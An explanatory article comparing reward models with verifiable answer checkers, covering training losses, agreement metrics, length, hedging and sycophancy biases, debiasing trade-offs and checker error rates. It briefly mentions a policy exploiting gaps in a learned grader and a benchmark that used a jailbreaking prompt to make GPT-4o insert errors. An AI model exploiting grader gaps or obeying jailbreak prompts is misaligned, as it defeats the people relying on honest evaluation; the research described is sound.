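# How reliable reward models are as evaluators, compared with checkers of verifiable answers

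## What are reward models and answer checkers, and how can they be compared?

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good a language model's output is for a given prompt. It learns from examples of better and worse outputs. An answer checker is a program that passes or fails an output by comparing its final answer with a reference answer (the known correct one), by testing a constraint stated in the prompt, or by running tests. Developers use both kinds of grader to train language models, with the grade as the reward, and to measure what a finished model can do.

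Many requests to a language model have no answer key, so no checker exists for them. The exceptions are mathematics, programming, factual questions and very precise instructions. On these tasks, researchers can run a reward model and a checker on the same outputs to measure how often they disagree.

### How a reward model learns to score

Reward models are usually trained on pairs of outputs for the same prompt $x$, a chosen one $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists human rankings, ground-truth signals and the judgements of other language models as sources for these labels. Some reward models therefore learn from a checker's verdicts.

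Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard construction. The developer takes an existing language model and adds a small linear layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token of the output into a single number, $r(x, y)$. A formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 then links these numbers to preferences:

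$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that the chosen output beats the rejected one. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

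If the two outputs have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen output is two points ahead, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly adjusts the network toward reversing the order.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every output for a given prompt doesn't change the loss. Training therefore doesn't set a zero point or a score above which an output counts as correct. Because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, training also doesn't force scores for different prompts onto a common scale. A score of 3.1 is hard to interpret on its own. To get a pass or a fail from such a model, the user has to pick a threshold, and the choice matters. Experiments are needed to find out whether the scores track correctness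 in practice or something that merely accompanies it.

One variant, the outcome reward model in the sense Lambert prefers, learns from single outputs labelled correct or incorrect, and its score estimates the probability that the answer is right. For a label $\hat{y}$ of 1 or 0 and a predicted probability $p$, its loss is $-[\hat{y}\log p + (1-\hat{y})\log(1-p)]$. This score has a natural threshold, at least on outputs like those in the training data. Another variant, the process reward model, scores each step of a solution, and the user then has to combine the step scores into one number, for instance by taking their mean or minimum.

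Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, also distinguish discriminative reward models, which output a score directly, from generative ones, which write a critique from which software extracts the score. Generative models are usually slower because they have to write text before the score can be extracted.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

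A mathematics checker extracts the answer from the output, normalises it, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit of four such programs, Xin (2026) points out that each step is a design decision that can go wrong in its own way.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a problem with an answer checker in the company's public ranking of open models. One of the ranking's tests used 1,324 hard problems from a well-known mathematics dataset. The original checker required each output to end with a fixed sentence announcing the final answer. If an output ended "So it's 1/9" instead, the checker could not extract an answer and marked the output wrong, even if 1/9 was correct.

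Normalisation turns the extracted text into a mathematical object. For example, "100%" should become 1, and a union of two intervals should become a set the software can work with. The old checker could not parse either. The next step is to compare the answers, which includes deciding whether 0.333333 matches 1/3 and whether "k = 1" matches "1". The old checker rejected both matches, but its replacement, a library called Math-Verify, accepts them.

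Checkers can define equivalence strictly or loosely. One program in Xin's audit first checks for an exact string match, then for numbers within a relative tolerance of one in ten thousand, and finally tries symbolic algebra. A reward function in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed, and otherwise compares them as strings. The same code could therefore accept "0.5" for "1/2" on one machine and reject it on another.

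A checker can also crash or run out of time before returning a verdict. Xin records these cases separately from rejections, which is good practice because an ungraded output may still be correct. Much software counts ungraded outputs as wrong.

For code, the checker runs the program against unit tests instead of using an answer key. Each test supplies an input and compares the program's output with the expected result. For precise instructions, a short function tests whether the response meets the constraint. Malik and colleagues give the example "Answer without the letter u", which one line of code can check.

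A pass therefore covers only what the program examined, which in mathematics is usually the last line of the output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, note that the standard of correctness is itself a choice. If the standard is sound reasoning, then passing a right answer reached through flawed steps is a grading error. Checkers also vary greatly in how often they misjudge the final answer.

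### What each grader has to work with

Factual questions don't fit neatly with either reward models or simple answer checkers. They have a known answer, but people can phrase it in many ways, and string comparison handles that variation poorly. The common solution is a model-based verifier, a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the output, and decides whether the output matches. The grading prompt in FlagEvalMM, an evaluation package, includes worked examples. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, the reference is "Malia and Sasha", and the prompt lists both "Malia" and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as incorrect.

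An LLM judge is also a language model with a grading prompt, but it usually works without the reference answer. In the best-known version, which Lambert reproduces, the model is given a user's question and two outputs, and writes a short explanation before choosing one output or declaring a tie. To judge a mathematics answer without a reference, the model more or less has to solve the problem itself, rather than just compare the answer with the reference.

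| Grader | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Output, plus a reference answer, constraint or tests | Pass or fail, sometimes no verdict |
| Model-based verifier | Prompt, output and reference answer | Usually match or no match |
| LLM judge | Prompt and one or more outputs, usually no reference | A score or a preference |
| Reward model | Prompt and output, usually no reference | A score |

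Papers use these names loosely, and "verifier" can mean any of the four, so readers need to check whether a paper's grader had the reference answer.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured how much a reference answer helps language models grade outputs. They collected 2,000 outputs to reasoning problems, half of them correct according to human annotators, and had the same models grade them with and without the reference. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, graded 95.8% of outputs correctly with the reference and 78.9% without it. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model lost more than a third of its advantage over chance. Most of the other models lost between 5 and 19 points. The smallest, with a billion parameters, scored about 44% either way, no better than chance.

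Real pipelines mix these kinds of evaluator. Hazy Research's *math500*, an evaluation tool from Stanford, uses a language model to judge whether two answers are equivalent, and falls back on extraction and normalisation if that fails. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a different mixture. A model judges whether an output meets each item on a written list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of those decisions. The list breaks a vague question into narrower ones, but a model still answers them.

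### Why developers use both

In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model in training) produces several outputs for each prompt, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the outputs with above-average scores more likely. Practitioners tend to prefer a program as the grader where one can do the scoring. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, explains that a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, while a learned model has gaps that the policy can find and exploit. The book advises making the task checkable if at all possible.

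Answer checkers often can't be used because they need reference answers. Liu and colleagues point out that most checkers also give no feedback until the solution is finished, which gives little guidance on which step went wrong. A reward model can score an answer to a new question that has no reference, and a process reward model can score a partial solution. Even when a reference exists, the answer may be too complicated to check with rules. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained models on problems with answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. They found rule-based checking fragile on these answers, so they used a language model to check them against the reference.

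The same split applies to evaluation. The checkers that supply training rewards also score outputs to produce the accuracy figures on mathematics benchmarks. Reward models mostly evaluate outputs out of public view, by filtering training data or choosing which of several outputs a user sees.

### Measuring agreement

Comparisons of a reward model with a checker usually treat the checker's verdicts as correct, by convention, and count how often the reward model disagrees with them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, which compares a cheap grader with a stronger one, rightly warns that agreement with the stronger grader does not establish correctness. The example below assumes a perfect checker.

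In a hypothetical example, a checker passes 60 of 100 outputs. The reward model, with a threshold applied to its scores, accepts 48 of those 60 and 12 of the 40 that the checker fails. The two graders agree on 48 passes and 28 fails, so raw agreement is 76%. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reward model accepts, is 12 of 40, or 30%. The false negative rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects, is 12 of 60, or 20%.

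Youden's J puts the two error rates into one number:

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate} = 1 - 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.5$$

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, no matter how often it accepts answers.

Cohen's kappa starts from raw agreement instead and subtracts what chance would produce. Both graders accept 60% of the outputs here. If their verdicts were independent, they would both accept 36% and both reject 16%, and so agree on 52%. Kappa is the achieved share of the agreement still available above that level:

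$$\kappa = \frac{0.76 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.5$$

Now suppose a better model produced the outputs, so that 90 of the 100 are correct, and the reward model's error rates stayed the same.

| | 60 correct outputs | 90 correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 48 of 60 | 72 of 90 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| Raw agreement | 76% | 79% |
| Youden's J | 0.5 | 0.5 |
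| Cohen's kappa | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pass rate according to the reward model | 60% | 75% |
| Raw agreement if a grader accepts everything | 60% | 90% |

Raw agreement goes up and kappa goes down, even though the reward model is no better or worse than before. The strongest evidence against raw agreement is in the last row, where a grader that accepts every output beats the reward model by eleven points on the second set. Readers can learn almost nothing from a figure like "79% agreement with ground truth" unless the paper also reports the share of correct outputs.

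The pass rates deserve a look too. On the first set the reward model's pass rate is exactly right, 60%, although the two graders disagree on 24 individual outputs. Its errors happen to cancel. On the second set they don't, and a true improvement of 30 points shows up as 15. The halving is no accident. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that if $x$ is the true pass rate, the grader reports

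$$\text{false positive rate} + J \cdot x$$

so any true difference between two models shrinks by a factor of J. This is their main argument for choosing graders by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is the same information rescaled to $(J+1)/2$.

In one of their cases, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of which are violations. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless outputs. The second catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because harmless outputs are so common, but the first has a higher J, 0.61 against 0.49.

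Collot and colleagues also reject kappa for this purpose, because it measures consistency between two labellers, and correcting for chance is irrelevant when one of them is the ground truth. That seems right as long as the checker is correct. If the checker is doubtful, kappa can at least be used without assuming which grader is wrong.

J is the same in both columns only because the example holds the error rates fixed. A different model or harder prompts can change those rates, so a J measured on one set of outputs may not carry over to another.

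### Measures that need no threshold

All of the above depends on where the user sets the threshold. Pairwise accuracy needs no threshold. It measures how often a correct output gets a higher score than a wrong output to the same prompt, so chance is 50%. This suits the way reward models learn, and most reward-model benchmarks use it or a close variant. *RewardBench 2* mostly compares one correct output with three wrong ones, which lowers chance to 25%.

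AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random correct output outscores a random wrong one. The curve plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the threshold moves, and J at any threshold is the curve's height above the diagonal that represents random guessing. Pairwise accuracy compares outputs to the same prompt, whereas AUC usually pools outputs from all prompts, so the two can differ. Suppose a reward model gives the correct and wrong outputs scores of 5 and 4 on an easy prompt, and 2 and 1 on a hard one. Pairwise accuracy is perfect, but the wrong output to the easy prompt outscores the correct output to the hard one, so the pooled AUC is 0.75 and no single threshold separates the correct outputs from the wrong ones.

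Best-of-N uses a grader to choose among a model's outputs, and it can also test the grader. The model produces N outputs for a prompt, the grader scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. A checker can then measure how often the kept output is correct. This test depends only on which output the grader ranks first. For example, if 8 of 16 outputs are correct, a reward model might rank one wrong output first, then all 8 correct ones, then the other 7 wrong ones. Its pairwise accuracy on that prompt is 87.5%, but best-of-16 returns a wrong answer.

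## What does a reward model's score measure?

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a number $b(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ doesn't change the loss, even if the number differs between prompts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no amount of comparison data is enough to tell the original scores from the shifted ones. Statisticians call $b(x)$ non-identifiable.

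The problem is milder in classical statistics. If the comparisons connect all the items, the scores have only one free constant, which the analyst fixes by convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero, which minimises the total variance of the estimates. In reward-model data, outputs are compared only with other outputs to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant.

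The earlier AUC example had scores of 5 and 4 on an easy prompt and 2 and 1 on a hard one, with a pooled AUC of 0.75. Subtracting 3 from both scores on the easy prompt raises the AUC to 1 without changing the training loss. The two models are therefore equally good by the training objective, but only the one with shifted scores has a threshold, such as 1.5, that separates correct from wrong answers on both prompts.

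In practice the network's architecture and starting weights settle the constants. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, writes the linear layer that produces the score as

$$r = w^\top h + b_0$$

where $h$ is the internal state that the layer reads, $w$ holds its weights and $b_0$ is a fixed number. That number cancels in every comparison too, so the loss never pushes it up or down. The rest of the score depends on weights that all prompts share, so scores for similar prompts may line up fairly well, but the loss doesn't require it. Published examples show how arbitrary the levels are. In Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, a correct explanation of why leaves change colour gets −3.05 from one reward model. In Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), *RM-Bench*, a false statement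 about Schrödinger's cat gets 4.47 from another.

The gap between two scores does have a meaning. Suppose a share $p$ of labellers would choose one output over the other, and call the gap $d$. The average loss on that pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(d)=p$, or $d=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The ideal gap is therefore the log-odds of the label. If 95% of labellers would reject an output over an obvious typo, the ideal gap is 2.9. If only 60% would choose a correct solution over one with a subtle algebra mistake, the ideal gap is 0.4, even though the mistake makes the answer wrong and the typo doesn't.

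To turn a score into a probability of correctness, developers need what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls an additional calibration layer. A simple one fits $\sigma(a\,r+c)$, where $r$ is the score, to outputs that a checker has already graded. The threshold for passing therefore comes from the checker, and a single $c$ can't remove offsets that differ between prompts. An outcome reward model doesn't have this problem because it learns from correct and incorrect labels. If it gives a wrong output a log-odds of −2, its loss is 0.13. Adding 4 to the score raises the loss to 2.13, so training determines the score's absolute level.

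Standard training also uses the score at only one position, the end of the output. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the same preference pairs. With standard training, their scores at the last token picked the preferred output in 84% to 94% of held-out pairs, but their scores halfway through did so in only 48% to 60%, which is close to chance. In one example, a list of Fibonacci numbers had a 10 where the 8 should be, and the running score fluctuated without marking the error. Adding loss terms that tie the intermediate scores to the final one raised halfway accuracy to 89% on the largest model.

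### A preferred output need not be correct

A preference label records which of two outputs a person or a program preferred. If labellers judged only on correctness and made no mistakes, the label would always identify the correct output when one answer was right and the other wrong. When both were right, the label would have to depend on something else, because the standard loss can't represent a tie, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. A checker passes both answers, but a reward model combines clarity, tone, safety and correctness into one number, so it can give two correct answers very different scores.

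Labellers also miss errors. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much labellers' information and tools matter. They started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and added human-labelled data. When the labellers saw only the conversation and the two outputs, the average rose to 71.4. When they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer needed, it rose to 72.1. When they could also use search engines and other language models, and have code run for them, it rose to 74.2. Some of those benchmarks cover taste and safety, so the gain doesn't reflect correctness alone, but reading two answers side by side is evidently a weak way to find out which is right.

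The labels also correlate with other features, such as length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier figures showing that the longer output is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Although this imbalance is mild, the scores of reward models trained on such data correlate strongly with length. This is unsurprising, because using any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, and length is much easier for the network to detect than an algebra mistake.

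### Training on correctness doesn't settle it

A developer can avoid the mismatch in the labels by training a reward model on correctness directly, but the model may still learn to rely on features that only correlate with correctness. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four such models on mathematics problems. They sampled 32 solutions per question, changed part of the reward model's input, and measured how much the score changed.

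Of the three edits to the question, deleting it changed the reward scores least. Pairing the solution with a different question changed them more, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Among cuts to the input, deleting every reasoning step and leaving only the final answer changed the scores most. That deletion wouldn't change a checker's verdict, because a checker compares only the final answer with the reference.

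Xu and colleagues then used the altered inputs to choose among several solutions and measured how often the highest-scoring one was correct. The figures below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| What the reward model received | 7B Qwen policy, best of 16 | 1B Llama policy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, single solution | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
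| Solution only | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Question, first half of steps missing | 66.4% | 32.2% |
| Question, second half of steps missing | 64.5% | 32.6% |
| Wrong question, full solution | 64.7% | 24.0% |

The Qwen results show little because selection gains only three points. The Llama results are more informative. Selection gains 10.4 points when the reward model is given the question and 7.4 when it isn't, so about 70% of the gain remains without the question. The gain disappears when the reward model is given the wrong question.

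Xu and colleagues show that reward models' scores depend heavily on whether a solution looks complete and is coherent, and a wrong solution can meet both conditions. They conclude more broadly that reward models assess coherence more than they understand the problem, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A solution usually restates much of the question, so deleting the question removes less information than it seems to. Changing the numbers in the question makes a previously correct solution wrong, so a good grader's score should change, but the experiment recorded only the size of the change, not its direction.

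### RM-Bench: correct and plain against wrong and polished

Many tests of reward models compare an output from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. *RM-Bench* avoids this for roughly four fifths of its prompts by using GPT-4o to write both the correct and the wrong output. In mathematics and code, reference answers and unit tests determined which outputs were correct. In general conversation, a jailbreaking prompt made GPT-4o insert factual errors, which human annotators confirmed. In the fourth domain, safety, an uncensored Llama model wrote the wrong outputs to harmful requests.

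One example compares true and false sentences about Schrödinger's cat. The reward model gives 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence false but lowers the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raises its score to 4.66, above the correct one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 0.18 is a 54% preference for the false sentence, so the model scored the true and false sentences almost equally in both comparisons.

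The benchmark has three versions of each output: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. In the conversation domain, correct outputs average 40 tokens in the concise version and 423 in the formatted one. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct output has the richer style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the wrong output has the richer style in the three hard ones. A grader that responded only to style would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones, while one that responded only to content would score about the same on all three.

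The original tests covered nearly 40 reward models. One of the best at the time, from the first Skywork-Reward series, averaged 70.1% overall and 46.6% on the hard pairs, worse than a coin toss. Liu and colleagues later published this comparison with their own Skywork-Reward-V2 models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
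| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with recycled pairs added | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The gap between easy and hard accuracy shrinks from 47 points in the first row to 4 in the last. Normal accuracy also rises by 25 points, so the new models are better at finding the error as well as less sensitive to style.

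The Skywork team credits the training data. They began with 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Over eight rounds, people checked a small set of pairs, language models labelled similar pairs using the human labels as examples, and a search found more pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. Two reward models and a group of language models then filtered the millions of remaining pairs. The recycled pairs in the last row are discarded pairs with their labels reversed. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the starting model.

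This is strong evidence that curation can greatly reduce style bias. The choice of network also matters, because the same 26 million pairs produced hard scores of 86.5% with a Llama network and 70.1% with a Qwen network of the same size. The benefit doesn't carry over to every test. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test from users' votes in which the preferred output is at a stylistic disadvantage. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model agreed with the votes on 23% of these pairs, against 60% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. Votes measure preference, so the result doesn't show that the model fails to recognise correct answers, but it does show that style still affects the model's score despite carefully curated training data.

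### Length, hedging and agreement with the user

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for several biases on questions with known answers. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one was a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was a 2023 model built on the DeBERTa network.

The test for length used GSM8K problems. A language model wrote a correct solution of about 171 words and a wrong one of about 184, then padded the correct one to about 477. If length didn't affect the score, the padded and unpadded versions would outscore the wrong solution equally often.

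To test hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the correct answer and measured how much less often it beat a plainly stated wrong one. To test agreement with the user, often called sycophancy, they selected questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt and counted how often that suggestion won. The hedging and agreement figures cover four sets of questions on mathematics and general knowledge.

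| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Accuracy lost to hedging | User's wrong suggestion wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9 points | 63% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23 points | 24% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27 points | 31% |

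The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct from wrong solutions to these problems when their lengths match, but padding the correct ones makes it look quite accurate. In the four newer models, the same padding lowers accuracy by 8 to 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data designed to remove the preference for long answers. A correct solution should still rank above a wrong one when it is padded to nearly three times its length, though a reader might reasonably dislike the padding. Subtracting points for length, on the assumption that all reward models favour it, would make the newer models worse.

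Hedging produced some of the largest effects. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the Skywork Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Adding a hedge to a wrong answer lowered its score in more than 99% of cases, although doubt is appropriate when an answer is wrong. On one set of factual questions, however, the Allen Institute model scored hedged wrong answers above the unhedged versions 63% of the time. On tasks with an answer key, hedging doesn't affect the result from a checker that extracts the final answer.

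The agreement figures are more worrying, because each reward model had already ranked the correct option first on these questions, so lack of knowledge can't explain the results. Adding a sentence with the user's opinion still changed the result in a quarter to almost two thirds of cases, whereas a reference answer stays the same whatever the user thinks.

The same study found that scores were less sensitive to which language model an output resembles. The correlation between score and resemblance averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This could matter when a reward model compares outputs from different developers' systems, since part of the difference in scores may come from familiarity with one system's phrasing.

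### Correcting one bias can create another

Developers can reduce some of these biases without retraining. Fein and colleagues averaged the network's final internal states over padded correct solutions and over short ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $p$, of length one, that represents verbosity. They then removed the component along it from every internal state before computing the score:

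$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

For the larger Skywork Qwen model, accuracy on padded solutions rose from 71.0% to 81.4%, with almost no change on short ones. For the DeBERTa model, accuracy on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which suggests that its earlier accuracy came only from length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method didn't work for agreement with the user, because removing the agreement direction also reduced agreement with users who were right.

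The share of a reward model's score that each component appears to contribute isn't enough to show which components drive the score. In Nadaf's tests on two reward models, a component's apparent share didn't predict how much the score changed when he replaced that component's activity (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03).

Other corrections mostly trade one kind of error for another. Shinoda and colleagues compared two existing corrections for length on a reward model called FsfairX. One subtracts a fixed amount per character, and the other estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts the estimate. Wang and colleagues instead changed how much each training pair counted, using measurements of how the pair affects easy, normal and hard losses, and retrained a Gemma model. Their RM-Bench results were:

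| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| With a fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| With the estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| With reweighted training pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

Normal accuracy barely moves in any of these cases. The corrections change how much style counts, but they don't make the reward model better at spotting a wrong answer. Removing the estimated length effect from FsfairX makes it more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones, which the overall figure doesn't show. A more detailed version of the reweighting did better. It raised accuracy by 10.2 points on hard pairs and lowered it by 5.6 on easy ones, but it also lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

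Some of the correlation between reward scores and length is justified. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a longer output contains more information, so it is more likely to include what the labeller wanted. Lamparth and colleagues likewise treat length as partly informative about quality and warn that removing all of its influence can discard useful signal. But the correctness of a particular mathematics answer doesn't depend on how long the solution is. A grader that relies on length when it can't follow the argument is guessing from typical cases, though it may be right more often than chance.

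The free constant for each prompt makes such corrections hard to test. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined the method that removes the estimated length effect, using five reward models and a set of general requests. Across all outputs pooled, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among outputs to the same prompt, however, the four newer models ended up with negative correlations, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The pooled figure also includes differences between prompts, which don't affect which output the reward model ranks first for a given prompt.

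They also found that penalizing one bias can strengthen another, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with the Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama model as the grader, and subtracted a penalty for each token. At the strongest setting, the average response was 170 tokens long, compared with 204 without the penalty. But the confidence that the trained model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and that confidence became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy dropped from 56% to 41% on open trivia questions but didn't change on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Training with the same reward model and no length penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the higher confidence and lower accuracy.

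The proposed mechanism is plausible. Hedging takes up tokens, and reward models already score hedged answers lower, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping hedges. But the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the whole loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell a lot while confidence rose only slightly, and shorter answers may also have left the policy less room to work out or recall the facts. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, with four training runs at each setting.

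Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no benchmark computed on a fixed set of outputs can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if it uses the true quality of every output. They construct four cases that have identical scores, qualities and features on the test set and differ only in the policy before training. That policy determines which outputs training makes more common, so the same correction succeeds in one case and fails in another. None of 30 published works on reducing these biases reported enough to rule out substitution.

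Their remedy is to use the reward model for selection or training before and after the correction, and to measure both the quality of the outputs and the biases that the correction didn't target. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. On tasks with an answer key, a checker can measure quality, but someone still has to measure the other features separately.

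## How often are the checkers themselves wrong?

When a comparison treats the checker's verdicts as correct, the checker's mistakes count against the reward model. Most of these mistakes come from problems with the reference answer, the extraction of the answer from the output, the rules for deciding whether two answers are equivalent, or, for code, the tests.

Mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. They pass an answer only if their rules can match it to the reference answer, so they reject correct answers in notation that the rules don't cover. Code tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because a program passes unless a test exposes a fault.

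### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, even a checker that compares answers perfectly will reject the right answer and accept any output that repeats the mistake. If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%.

Estimates of how often reference solutions and labels are wrong vary a lot by dataset. Gupta and Joshi cite earlier work that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems, and in 62% of a sample of annotated database queries. They also cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. These labels mark individual steps of mathematics solutions as right or wrong, and developers use them to train process reward models, so labeling errors affect reward models as well as checkers.

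A reference can also be incomplete, for instance if an equation has two solutions and the answer key lists only one. In one experiment in the same survey, researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad training labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually correct and had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

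### Extraction and parsing

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a mathematics checker that lost the exponent when it parsed $a^2$. It was one of several that the team tried before training Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model. A checker that loses the exponent only in the model's answer rejects a correct answer, and if it loses the exponent in the reference answer too, it could accept $a^3$ for $a^2$. The team switched to Math-Verify, but found that parsing the reference directly could change the expression. They fixed this by putting the reference in the same boxed format that models use for their final answers.

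Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. One reason is that programs are designed for different input formats. Xin put correct answers in a box and found that Math-Verify accepted 75% of them when set to look for LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics, but 8% when set to look for plain expressions. A simpler program that only normalises strings accepted none. Xin doesn't count these rejections as defects, because a program that only compares answers may rely on another program to extract them. That is fair, but a developer who combines incompatible programs will still get incorrect grades.

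### Equivalence rules

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give two examples of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected. One question asks how many points inside a polygon with $n$ sides are crossings of its diagonals. The reference is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four corners, and the model answered

$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$$

which is the same number written out. The other question asks for an angle. The reference is $\pi/4$ and the model answered 45°. To accept these answers, a checker needs a rule for the notation $C_n^4$ and a rule for converting degrees, and it should probably apply the second rule only if the question is about angles.

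To measure how often such failures happen, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two outputs per question. Given the question and the reference answer, GPT-4o labelled whether each output's answer was equivalent to the reference. Its labels agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000, with a kappa of 0.93. They then ran three rule-based checkers on the outputs of one fairly strong open model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They also tested the checkers on a general science dataset, with results in the last column.

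| Share of correct outputs rejected | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL checker | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math checker | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

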